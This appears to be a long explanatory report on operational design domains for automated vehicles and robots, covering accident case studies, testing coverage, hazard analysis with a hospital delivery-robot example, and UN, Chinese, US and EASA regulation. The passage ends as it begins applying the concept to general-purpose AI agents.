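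Since the Williston crash, NHTSA has begun requiring manufacturers to report crashes involving partial automation, and a recent federal standard for emergency braking covers scenarios like the two Ford crashes. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA's defects office also opened an investigation. But NHTSA has not set performance standards for driver monitoring, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to require cars to record more data about their automation. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new car models to record the state of all their safety systems.

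### Five kinds of error

The errors in these cases fall into five groups. The hospital examples are illustrative.

| Error | Example from the accidents | Equivalent for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Condition omitted | The specification for Ariane 5's inertial unit left out the rocket's trajectory | The ODD covers water on the floor but not grip |
| Range wrong | BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but its cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 | Engineers set a speed limit from tests on dry vinyl and apply it to polished floors |
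| Condition inferred from a poor proxy | The A320 used strut load and wheel speed to detect a landing | The robot assumes that a floor is dry because no cleaner has reported water |
| Condition stated but not enforced | Autopilot worked on roads that its manual told drivers to avoid | Staff can send the robot down corridors outside its ODD |
| Condition changed after approval | Software that was safe on Ariane 4 flew on a faster rocket | The hospital changes to a more slippery polish |

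The groups overlap. The range assumed for the horizontal bias was right until the software was moved to another rocket, and the omission of that rocket's trajectory from the specification then hid the change. The BlueCruise error could also count as an omitted relation instead of a wrong range. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A map-based lock can keep a car off the wrong roads, but it cannot help engineers notice that a specification omits a trajectory.

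Adding a second safeguard does not help much if it depends on the same assumption as the first. The A320 had two ways to detect a landing, but a fast touchdown on a wet runway could defeat both. Ariane 5 had two inertial units with the same limit on the same number. The Mach-E had cruise control and emergency braking, but neither was dependable at high speed, at night, with a stationary car ahead. In the hospital, measuring the floor's grip would protect the robot from a slippery polish, but a second cleaner's report would not, because cleaners look for water.

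### Why these accidents cannot show how common such errors are

Investigators study crashes, but an error in the stated conditions causes a crash only if the machine meets circumstances that expose it. Ariane 4 flew with the same type of inertial unit as Ariane 5 and the same unprotected conversion, but its trajectory never produced a value large enough to cause the failure, so an inquiry that looked only at Ariane 4's accidents would not have found the error.

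The number of accidents also does not show whether there are many errors that rarely matter or a few that often do. If 100 systems each had a wrong condition that caused one accident in 100 years of use, together they would have about one accident a year. So would ten systems with errors that each caused one accident every ten years. To tell the two situations apart, someone would have to examine the specifications of systems that have not crashed.

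Accidents may also give a misleading picture of which kinds of error are most common. Investigators can easily find that a driver ignored a condition in the manual by comparing the manual with the record of the trip. If the condition was omitted from the manual, they have no text to compare, and may blame the operator without noticing the omission.

The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data on crashes involving partial automation are probably incomplete. It found that Ford's remote data collection did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information.

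## Why is specifying the conditions a safety-critical task, and how is it checked?

Investigators usually find an error in the stated conditions only after an accident. Engineers may miss it earlier because they base most of their checks on the operational design domain (ODD). They use the ODD to decide which hazards to analyse, which training data to collect, which tests to run and which readings a runtime monitor should check. If the ODD omits a condition that matters, these checks will probably omit it too.

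### One omission and four clean reports

Suppose the hospital's engineers had left floor grip out of the delivery robot's ODD. The hazard analysts would consider water, slopes and poor light, but not polish. The testers and the engineers who build the braking model would collect their data on ordinary dry vinyl. The monitor's designers would choose sensors for the listed attributes. All four groups would report no problem, and the safety case would present their reports as four separate pieces of evidence.

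If four independent checks each missed one error in ten, only one error in 10,000 would get past them all. That is a reasonable estimate for coding mistakes, because a test can catch what a reviewer overlooked. But if all four checks take their list of conditions from the ODD, they will probably all miss a condition it omits, so the chance of an undetected omission is close to the chance of the omission itself. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once, as when Ariane 5's two inertial units both failed because they ran the same software.

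Ryan and McDermid describe how one human-written account of the conditions shapes data collection, testing, verification and use in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* *The Safety of Autonomy* points out that engineers still have to look for single points of failure in autonomous systems. An ODD can be a single point of failure even though it is a document, not a component.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) requires engineers to look for common causes throughout development. It also requires the safety case to include a separate argument, with its own evidence, that the stated operating context is good enough to support safe operation.

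### How much of the risk lies outside the ODD?

In this illustrative calculation, a system causes harm once in 10 million hours inside its ODD. It spends 0.1 per cent of its hours outside the ODD without detecting it, and there it causes harm once in 1,000 hours. The overall rate of harm per hour is

0.999 × 0.0000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000011

About 91 per cent of this harm comes from the hours outside the ODD, and harm is 11 times as frequent overall as it is inside the ODD. A group of 20 hospital robots that runs for a combined 58,400 hours a year would injure someone about once in 16 years, compared with once in 171 years at the rate inside the ODD.

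Making this system ten times safer inside its ODD would reduce the total risk by only 8 per cent, whereas halving the undetected hours outside it would reduce the risk by 45 per cent. These results depend on how dangerous the outside conditions are. If harm outside the ODD occurred once in 100,000 hours, the hours spent there would account for about 9 per cent of the risk.

The 0.1 per cent is also the hardest figure to obtain, for the same reason that the automated trucks' rate of missed snow is hard to obtain. A developer who reports only the rate of harm inside the ODD may leave out most of the risk.

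### Why can't engineers list every combination?

An ODD with 20 attributes and only four possible values for each has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. Testing them all at one simulated test a second would take about 35,000 years.

Pairwise testing is a practical alternative. Testers choose a set of tests in which every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 3,040 combinations to cover. Each test covers 190 of them, so a few dozen tests are enough if they are chosen well.

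Evidence suggests that pairwise testing finds many faults in ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports studies in which one or two factors caused most failures, and nearly all failures involved no more than six. But pairwise tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Forty tests can cover at most 62.5 per cent of the three-way combinations of 20 attributes, and at most 16 per cent of the four-way ones. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the untested share of combinations to help estimate the remaining risk.

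Researchers also use pairwise coverage for automated driving. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines it with coverage of single categories to judge sets of simulated tests, because failures often come from interactions between context and a vehicle's behaviour. But pairwise tests leave out the frequencies that Wiesbrock argues testers need to predict a failure rate.

All these percentages are based only on the listed attributes. If the hospital's list has no entry for grip, testers can cover every pair without testing on a polished floor. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues: the share of the ODD that recorded scenarios cover, and the share of recorded driving that fits the catalogue of scenarios. The second can expose an omission, because a recording that fits no category shows that the catalogue is incomplete.

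### Counting the gaps in an aircraft system's tests

Under European aviation guidance, test data should cover the whole ODD, but the guidance doesn't specify how to demonstrate this. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to demonstrate coverage for the system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided its five variables into small ranges, which gave 55,296,000 combinations, and then reduced that number in two stages.

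First, they ignored the system's previous advice and assumed that the other aircraft was flying level, which left 192,000 combinations. They then removed those in which the aircraft were too far apart in height to meet in the time remaining. For example, with ten seconds to go and a maximum climb rate of 3,200 feet a minute, an aircraft can close a gap of only about 530 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 combinations.

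The group had 1.97 million records from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.6 per cent. A large data set can therefore leave most of an ODD untested. The simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figure does not show that the system is unsafe. The method also lists the missing combinations, which testers can turn into new scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues' claim that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination is doubtful. Two aircraft that are moving apart could converge again if the system gave bad advice, which is what the tests are meant to find. The assumption of level flight also came from the simulations the group already had. Even testing all 76,416 combinations would provide no evidence about encounters with a climbing or descending aircraft.

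The group also acknowledges that a combination counts as covered after one scenario, even if the system behaves incorrectly. Coverage shows where engineers have tested a system, but they need other evidence that it is safe there.

### Open contexts and attributes that people would not choose

Safety engineers call an environment an open context if nobody can fully specify it in advance because it is too complex or keeps changing. Public roads are an example. In *Bounding the open context* (2020), written for AAIP, a research programme at the University of York, Simon Burton of Bosch asks how engineers can know that they understand such an environment well enough to identify every critical situation. He answers that they can never fully know this, and recommends starting with a restricted set of scenarios and widening it as evidence from use accumulates.

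Ryan and McDermid warn that even a careful list may contain the wrong attributes. People describe driving conditions in terms such as rain, fog and road layout, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers and may respond to differences that people would not notice. Weather that is difficult for a human driver may be easy for the network, and vice versa. In one of their examples, an image-recognition program classified street art on a building as a bus. A taxonomy of roads and weather would probably not distinguish that wall from any other.

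They argue that refining the human-written ODD or adding training data will close a few gaps at best and may create false confidence. They suggest using that ODD to design the network, then probing the trained network to find the conditions in which it actually works. Engineers would use the results to choose monitors and other protection. Engineers would retrain the network only for a serious gap that they had no better way to handle, because retraining can change the conditions in which the network works.

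Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is, and their short position paper includes no experiment. Someone would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms a safety engineer could use. The runway tests by Dario and colleagues give the idea some support, since the monitor of the network's internal values performed best relative to the number of images it rejected. But the argument applies only to learned components. The hospital robot's wheels will slip on polish whatever its network has learned, so people still have to identify the physical conditions that affect braking.

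### York's method for defining the conditions

In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins recommend developing the description of the conditions alongside the hazard analysis, instead of finishing the description first. Their "context of safe operation" has three parts.

- The operational domain model describes the surroundings that the system must deal with, and restrictions such as working hours and prohibited areas. It is a specification, like an ODD, and not a record of what the system meets.
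- The operating scenarios describe what the system does there and what may happen while it does it.
- The autonomous capabilities describe what the system can sense, understand, decide and do.

Engineers start with a brief version of all three parts and analyse the hazards that arise when the parts interact. They use the results to write safety requirements, make design decisions and update the three parts, then repeat the process. A broad entry such as "moisture" stays broad until the analysis shows which kind matters. This may be water on the floor for one machine and droplets on a camera lens for another.

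Osborne and Hawkins used the method on a robot that delivers packages in an office. Their first model contained little more than rooms, corridors, stairs, a lift, walls, floors and doors. The hazard analysis then led them to look for objects that the sensors might miss. They tested the sensors on a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container under various lighting conditions, including darkness. No single sensor detected all three objects in every condition. From these tests they identified the sensors the robot needs in the dark and the combinations of lighting and sensor failures that would put it outside its normal conditions.

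A general list of building features would probably not have included a transparent container. It mattered because of the engineers' choice of sensors and where the robot had to drive, which is a good reason to consider all three parts together. However, Osborne and Hawkins demonstrated the method on only one application, built their models by hand, and had not yet integrated the process with established safety engineering.

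They also advise monitoring the variable that directly affects safety rather than one of its causes, for example friction instead of rainfall when a surface may be slippery. They say reliable technology for monitoring friction already exists, although the delivery robot still relies on the hospital's staff for this.

### Questioning the floor-grip assumption

The office-robot study used a hazard analysis method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study). Analysts apply guide words such as "less" or "late" to each part of a design and ask what would happen. They can do the same with an assumption. The illustrative table below applies five guide words to the assumption that the friction coefficient between the floor and the robot's tyres is at least 0.4.

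| Guide word | What could be wrong | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | Grip is below 0.4 | Staff use a new polish | Keep the robot out until someone measures the grip |
| Part of | Only part of the floor has enough grip | Staff measure the middle of the corridor, but the robot drives near the wall | Measure along the robot's route |
| Late | The result arrives after the robot does | Cleaners polish at night and maintenance staff measure in the morning | Close the corridor on the robot's map before polishing starts |
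| Other than | The result does not apply to this robot | Its tyres are more worn than the one used for the measurement | Measure with a worn tyre and set a wear limit |
| No | Nobody measures the grip | A contractor polishes the floor without telling the maintenance team | Put the duty to report polishing in the contract |

Most of these problems could occur even if 0.4 is the right limit. The engineers can find them by asking how each person gets the information the robot needs. They don't have to predict which polish the hospital will buy.

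But analysts can apply guide words only to assumptions that somebody has written down. They should therefore begin with the braking calculation rather than the taxonomy. At 1.0 m/s, the robot needs to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more to stop in time at a blind corner. The analysts can then list what this braking depends on, which will include grip, tyre condition, load and slope, even if the ODD lists none of them.

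### Searching for triggering conditions

A vehicle can cause harm even when no part has failed, if its design cannot cope with a situation. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) summarises the standard's approach. Developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness and lead to a hazard. They reduce the risk, verify that the system handles the known cases, and then search for unknown unsafe scenarios so that engineers can make them safe.

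Engineers can search for a triggering condition for the delivery robot by starting with a known weakness, its stopping distance, and combining conditions until the robot can no longer stop in time. Suppose the floor has passed its friction check, but the tyres have picked up polish and the robot can brake at only 0.6 m/s² on level ground. At 1.0 m/s it stops in about 1.13 m, within the 1.3 m limit.

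The ODD also permits slopes of up to 3 per cent. When the robot goes down such a slope, gravity reduces its braking by about 0.29 m/s². With clean tyres, which give braking of 1.0 m/s² on the level, it still stops in about 1.0 m on the slope. With polish on its tyres, its braking on the slope falls to about 0.31 m/s² and it needs 1.9 m to stop, so it would hit a person standing 1.5 m away at about 0.5 m/s.

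The triggering condition is therefore the combination of polish and slope. Pairwise tests would include it if both factors were on the testers' list, but testing polish and slope separately would miss it. The engineers can add a relation to the ODD that limits the robot to 0.8 m/s on downward slopes. The robot can apply this limit by itself because it has a tilt sensor.

### Generating rare scenarios

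Engineers cannot work through many such combinations by hand, so Hodge and colleagues automated part of the search by using a language model to write obstacle layouts for a simulated robot. The robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order. A second language model criticised each layout, and the first revised it. A simulator then ran each layout 50 times. If the robot often failed, the program prompted for similar layouts. Otherwise, it prompted for something new.

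The group compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot had more collisions and fewer successful runs in the language model's layouts. In one layout, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point led to 144 collisions in 50 runs. The written descriptions of the layouts helped the group identify this kind of cluster as a triggering condition.

The comparison favours the language model because it usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles, while the random layouts had one to ten in one set and five to ten in the other. Random layouts with ten obstacles each would have shown how much of the difference was due to crowding alone. The random layouts covered the room more evenly, and Hodge and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

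The method can still miss conditions omitted from the ODD because the language model works from a written description of the room, the robot and its requirements. It can arrange obstacles in ways the engineers did not consider, but it is unlikely to produce a slippery floor if the description does not mention grip and the simulator has no setting for it. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of how much of the unknown they have covered.

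### Independent review and change control

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, distinguishes the data that developers use for training and testing from verification data, which is used independently of the development team. Independent data helps to catch a system that works well only on its developers' own tests. But if both teams collect data from the same ODD, they can both miss the same condition. Reviewers should therefore write their own list of conditions before they read the developers' list. In the hospital, the reviewers should include cleaners and maintenance staff, who know what happens to the floors.

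Two groups working separately can also estimate how many conditions they have both missed. Suppose one group lists 12 relevant conditions and the other lists 10, with 8 on both lists. The second group found two-thirds of the first group's conditions, so its 10 may be about two-thirds of the total, or 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is probably missing. This estimate will be too low if some conditions are hard for everyone to think of.

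A review can also go out of date. Osborne and Hawkins require engineers to reassess the whole operating context when any of its three parts changes. Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, adds that a certified system may need to be re-examined when its owner moves it to a new environment or connects it to other systems, since the earlier assumptions may no longer hold. McDermid and Parsons (2023), in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, also call for changes to the site's safety procedures because, for example, staff may get too close to the new system.

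At the hospital, the assumption about grip could fail if someone ordered a cheaper polish and had no reason to think about the robots. To prevent this, the engineers can record who is responsible for each assumption and which events require a new check. For grip, these would include a change of polish, tyres or cleaning contractor. The purchasing department would then need approval from the person responsible for the grip assumption before changing the polish. Ryan and McDermid's argument implies that retraining a network should also require a new check, even if nobody has edited the ODD.

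### Can an ODD be too narrow or too detailed?

A developer could make a system look safer by excluding the conditions in which it performs badly. If the system still runs in those conditions, the same injuries occur but are counted as happening outside the defined context. Total injuries fall only if the system detects the excluded conditions and responds safely, or if somebody keeps it out of them. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require two safety claims, one for operation inside the defined context and one for operation outside it.

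Restrictions can also add risks. Burton points out that a car limited to certain light levels has to measure the light continuously, and that more restrictions can mean more handovers to the driver, which are risky. A restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the extra sensors and handovers cause.

A very detailed ODD has a different problem, because each new attribute with four values multiplies the number of combinations by four. Burton warns that engineers could add endless detail and still miss a property that matters. Osborne and Hawkins propose adding detail only when the hazard analysis shows a need for it. This keeps the document manageable, but the method relies on the analysts to recognise what matters and will not prompt them to add a property they have not thought of, such as polish.

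Some conditions will remain unknown whatever method is used to find them. Engineers can limit the consequences by introducing the robot gradually, with staff watching for conditions that nobody listed. If the staff see none in 3,000 hours, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that such conditions arise less than once in 1,000 hours, provided that the staff would recognise them and that later use is similar. If each lasted an hour, the robot could still spend up to 0.1 per cent of its time in them, the share that produced most of the risk in the earlier calculation. Reducing that limit to 0.01 per cent would take 30,000 hours with none seen, or about six months with 20 robots.

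A lower speed limit also gives some protection against conditions that nobody has identified. At 0.5 m/s, the robot can stop in time at a blind corner by braking at 0.11 m/s², about a fifth of the deceleration it needs at 1.0 m/s. However, its deliveries would take up to twice as long.

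## What do regulators require?

A manufacturer can lower its vehicle's speed limit, but in many countries a public authority decides whether the vehicle may be sold. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's papers, one committee adopted a new UN Regulation, now No. 185, and another established a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), now No. 26.

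The two sets of rules share a technical basis. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, they cover systems that can do all the driving within a defined ODD, from SAE level 3 upwards. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. The rules exclude level 2 systems, so they would not have applied to Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise in the crashes described earlier.

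### What must the manufacturer declare and show?

The manufacturer must first define exactly where the automated driving system (ADS) will be used, such as the type of road, according to *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* in the trade publication All About Industries. Because one car can have several automated features with different operational design domains (ODDs), a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* changes the wording on operation outside the ODD from "the ADS" to "an ADS feature".

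The UN texts do not include a taxonomy for describing the ODD, so two manufacturers could describe the same road in different terms. GlobalAutoRegs lists the taxonomy among the subjects left for a second phase of work. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, sees no benefit in going beyond ISO 34503. It argues that manufacturers already have a reason to be precise, because a loosely defined ODD gives them more conditions to test. That is true, but manufacturers can also reduce testing by excluding a difficult condition from the ODD.

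The manufacturer must then present a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, calls the safety case the draft GTR's "center of gravity". The evidence in the safety case comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show how far the simulations can be relied on. The authority reviews the evidence and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. It also audits the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The manufacturer must support the safety case with a safety management system, meaning its own procedures for finding and controlling risks.

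The draft of January 2026 contained some absolute requirements, including that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The Alliance objects that no system can meet this requirement, because sensors get blocked, other people behave unpredictably and vehicles need distance to stop. The objection is only partly convincing. A car that somebody else drives into has not caused the collision, so the rule does not prohibit every collision. But somebody has to decide what caused each crash, and the Alliance is right that a repeatable test cannot settle that.

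### What must happen at the boundary of the ODD?

If a person on board can take over, the vehicle may hand back control. Otherwise it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which the UN papers call a "mitigated risk condition". A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists leaving the operational design domain as one reason for doing so, along with collisions, faults, remote termination and failed handovers.

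The rules for handovers still have gaps. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the safety group ETSC pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They proposed that a vehicle with too little time for a handover should go straight to a minimal risk condition. They also want the system to check where the user is looking, whether the user can physically reach the controls, and whether the user has responded appropriately. Checking gaze alone can fail, as with BlueCruise, whose camera could record a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road.

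Where a vehicle should stop is also unsettled. Under a July 2026 revision to the draft guidance, a vehicle that does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes counts as having failed. The revision also removed provisions on the choice of stopping place, and the group postponed the question of how to treat cases where that choice contributes to a collision. If a car stops in a fast lane as its safety case describes and a lorry then hits it, the car might therefore not count as having failed to reach a minimal risk condition.

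### Who is the "competent and careful human driver"?

The general safety requirement is that the system performs "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The guidance proposed in July 2026 treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, allowing for differences between countries. They may compare the system with a model of a driver, data on real drivers, or a description of good driving behaviour. The guidance sets no preference among these approaches.

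The choice of model driver can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) can brake at 7 m/s², and an obstacle appears 50 m ahead. A model driver who reacts in 0.75 s stops after about 44 m. One who reacts in 1.5 s needs about 59 m and hits the obstacle at about 39 km/h. Both reaction times are plausible for an attentive person. An automated system that needs 55 m to stop does worse than the first driver but better than the second.

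A standard based on data from real drivers also depends on which drivers are included. A "careful" driver is presumably neither drunk nor on the phone, so an average over all drivers sets the standard too low. For example, if human drivers crash once in 500,000 km on average, and a quarter of those crashes involve drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, excluding those drivers raises the standard to about one crash in 667,000 km, assuming that they account for little of the distance driven.

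The Alliance objects that the benchmark has no baseline and no method for showing equivalence, and recommends waiting for measurable, scenario-based criteria. Such criteria would make results easier to compare, but someone would still have to choose the reaction time. Under the proposed guidance, the manufacturer chooses it and the authority decides whether to accept that choice.

### What must the manufacturer monitor after approval?

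Manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data about its automated driving, according to UN News (2026). The January draft divided reportable events into "significant" and "critical" occurrences, with thresholds that included an injury needing medical attention and a vehicle needing to be towed.

The Alliance considers these thresholds too broad. They could require a report when someone buys a bandage at a pharmacy, or when a car is towed after minor damage to a sensor. The Alliance prefers thresholds like those in the existing US reporting order. Reporting trivial events would take time, but the reports can also expose an error in the ODD. The existing US system is also a doubtful model, because the NTSB concluded that the system's data on partial automation are probably incomplete.

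The European Commission has tested measures that could give earlier warnings, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of human drivers. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good scores, but automated vehicles may crash in other ways. For example, an automated car that keeps a perfect following distance can still fail to recognise a stopped vehicle.

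An error in the ODD may require a change to the ODD itself. UN vehicle regulations normally require manufacturers to notify the approval authority when they modify an approved type. The authority then decides whether it needs new evidence. The Alliance finds the GTR unclear about changes to the ODD after certification. The second phase of UN work covers system updates, but draft proposals are not due until January 2029.

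In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested regulating AI in vehicles through manufacturers' procedures for data, testing and change control. One stated advantage is that the authority would not have to re-approve each update to a model. Skipping re-approval conflicts with Ryan and McDermid's warning that retraining a network can change the conditions in which it works. But frequent re-approval would delay safety fixes as well as risky changes. A reasonable compromise would be to let manufacturers release updates without re-approval only if they first repeat the tests that established the conditions in which the network works.

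### Why does the same text bind countries differently?

UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members mostly use type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Japan, South Korea and the EU use this system.

The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. It would take effect the same day, expected to be about 30 January 2027. A country can give notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date. The guidance on interpreting the rules is due for adoption in March 2027, so the first applications may be submitted before the guidance is final.

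Under mutual recognition, one authority's approval can admit a vehicle to many countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes minutes of a January 2026 meeting at which Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also apply to those that only receive an approval from another authority. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A country with unusual roads or weather may therefore rely on an authority unfamiliar with those conditions to check the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

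GTR No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty whose members include the US, China and Canada. The regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the text into its law. A member that cannot adopt the text sends the World Forum written notice with the reason.

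The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. According to EUR-Lex, UN regulations enter EU law either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to incorporate the new UN regulation soon after its adoption.

### China, the United States and European aviation

China has been the fastest to turn the shared draft into binding national law. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers level 3 and level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the government published the standard on 30 July 2026 and that it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules are based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

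If the user of a level 3 car fails to take over, for example, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and be capable of changing lanes to do so. This requirement addresses the danger of stopping in moving traffic, which the UN guidance leaves for later. It also makes the manoeuvre harder, since a car that has lost a sensor may not be able to check the next lane.

According to Inside Global Tech, the US had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026. NHTSA is currently working on voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 the agency invited comments on *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, an update to its 2017 guidance. It plans to publish draft chapters one at a time, possibly including some on safety cases and work zones. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended.

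US law also makes the GTR difficult to adopt as written. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so federal standards have to be objective enough for a company to determine whether it complies, and "competent and careful" is not. The Alliance suggested putting the testable requirements into safety standards and duties such as documentation and reporting into other regulations. It supported the GTR overall despite its objections.

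In European aviation, the company applying for certification defines the operating conditions, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, examines them. EASA's guidance uses "ODD" only for the machine-learning part, so an error can lie either in the conditions for the whole aircraft system or in translating them into inputs for the network. The guidance requires test data to cover the whole ODD, which is more specific than the UN rules' "reasonably foreseeable conditions", but applicants must work out how to demonstrate that coverage. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only systems that assist or work with people, whereas the UN rules extend to driverless vehicles.

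The table compares who has authority over the ODD. The entries on later changes and on errors reflect each system's general vehicle or aircraft law.

| Rules | Who writes the ODD? | Who checks it? | Who may change it after approval? | What follows if it proves wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer | The authority that grants approval | Manufacturer, with the authority's agreement where the change is significant | Corrective action; the authority can withdraw approval |
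| China, GB 44721-2026 | Manufacturer | Government, before the model goes on sale | Manufacturer, through the same approval system | Recall, or a halt to sales |
| United States | Manufacturer | No federal check before sale; some states require permits | Manufacturer, within any state permit | Federal investigation and recall |
| EASA | Applicant for certification | EASA | Applicant, with approval for major changes | An airworthiness directive, which operators must follow |

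More than one company may be involved in making an automated vehicle. Britain has raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, so that a supplier could sell it to several carmakers. This would avoid repeated audits, but according to the British paper, companies might withhold information from each other and legal responsibility could become unclear. A sound ODD needs both the supplier's knowledge of what its sensors can detect and the carmaker's knowledge of how the vehicle brakes.

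### Should a safety case be enough for approval?

The UN rules depend less on fixed tests than most vehicle regulations do. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

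The main argument for this approach is that no fixed list of tests can cover every situation on an open road, and a manufacturer that knows the test in advance can tune its system to pass. A safety case can also include evidence specific to the vehicle, since a motorway lorry and a city shuttle face different hazards. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) (2026) supports the draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

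Critics reply that the manufacturer then defines the terms on which it is judged. It writes the ODD, chooses the model of a careful driver and describes what counts as a successful stop. A proposal from SAE in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would go further, treating a performance problem found in service as an unreasonable risk only if it presents such a risk within the declared ODD.

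Under that rule, the delivery robot's slides on wet floors would not count, however many there were, because the ODD excludes water. The rule would also leave out most of the harm in the earlier calculation of risk outside the ODD. The guidance has a separate entry for features that operate outside their ODD, so these events can still be recorded, but an authority should include them when it judges the risk.

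The carmakers' Alliance also criticises the approach, arguing that rules about a company's internal processes do not set a minimum level of safety and that "third-party review does not resolve this subjectivity". It wants measurable performance criteria but doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess these systems across complex real situations. Until those criteria exist, its position would leave manufacturers to certify themselves without a fixed test or an outside review.

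Fixed tests would not remove the critics' concern, because whoever writes them also has to choose the conditions, as NHTSA did when it tested Autopilot's emergency braking. The stronger objection to the UN rules is that they do not always specify how an authority should check a claim. A British paper from September 2026 identifies requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessment. Systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task will be even harder to check, and Japan has asked the drafting group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

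An authority can rely less on the manufacturer by writing its own list of conditions before it reads the safety case. It can then use its power to demand further tests, including some just outside the declared ODD to check whether the vehicle detects that it is outside. This work requires engineers who understand both the system and the roads where it will drive. Under Britain's interpretation of UN Regulation No. 185, only the authority that grants the approval has to employ such engineers.

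## Can the method be applied to general-purpose AI agents?

The rules for vehicles assume that a manufacturer can say where people will use its product, but the maker of a general-purpose AI agent usually cannot. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling such agents, describes an AI agent as a large language model combined with tools. Tools are functions that gather information, such as reading an email, or have effects, such as making a bank transfer. A general-purpose agent takes on a wide range of tasks that users describe in plain language. Any guarantee about it would still need both a behaviour limit and stated conditions.

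### What would an AI system's ODD contain?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving to AI systems in general. The paper is dated 7 March 2023, and its publisher, Trail of Bits, announced it a week later in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), but it did not appear on a preprint server until June 2026. The models Khlaaf names, such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, mainly produced text or images and did not act through tools.

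Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general model's risks across every conceivable use. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Each intended use of an AI model should likewise have its own risk assessment, based on an ODD with five categories:

- The application is the field of use, such as health, law or finance.
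- Users and agents include the people who use the system, the people its data describe, and anyone who oversees it.
- The vector is the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the user interface.
- Protected characteristics include age, disability and race.
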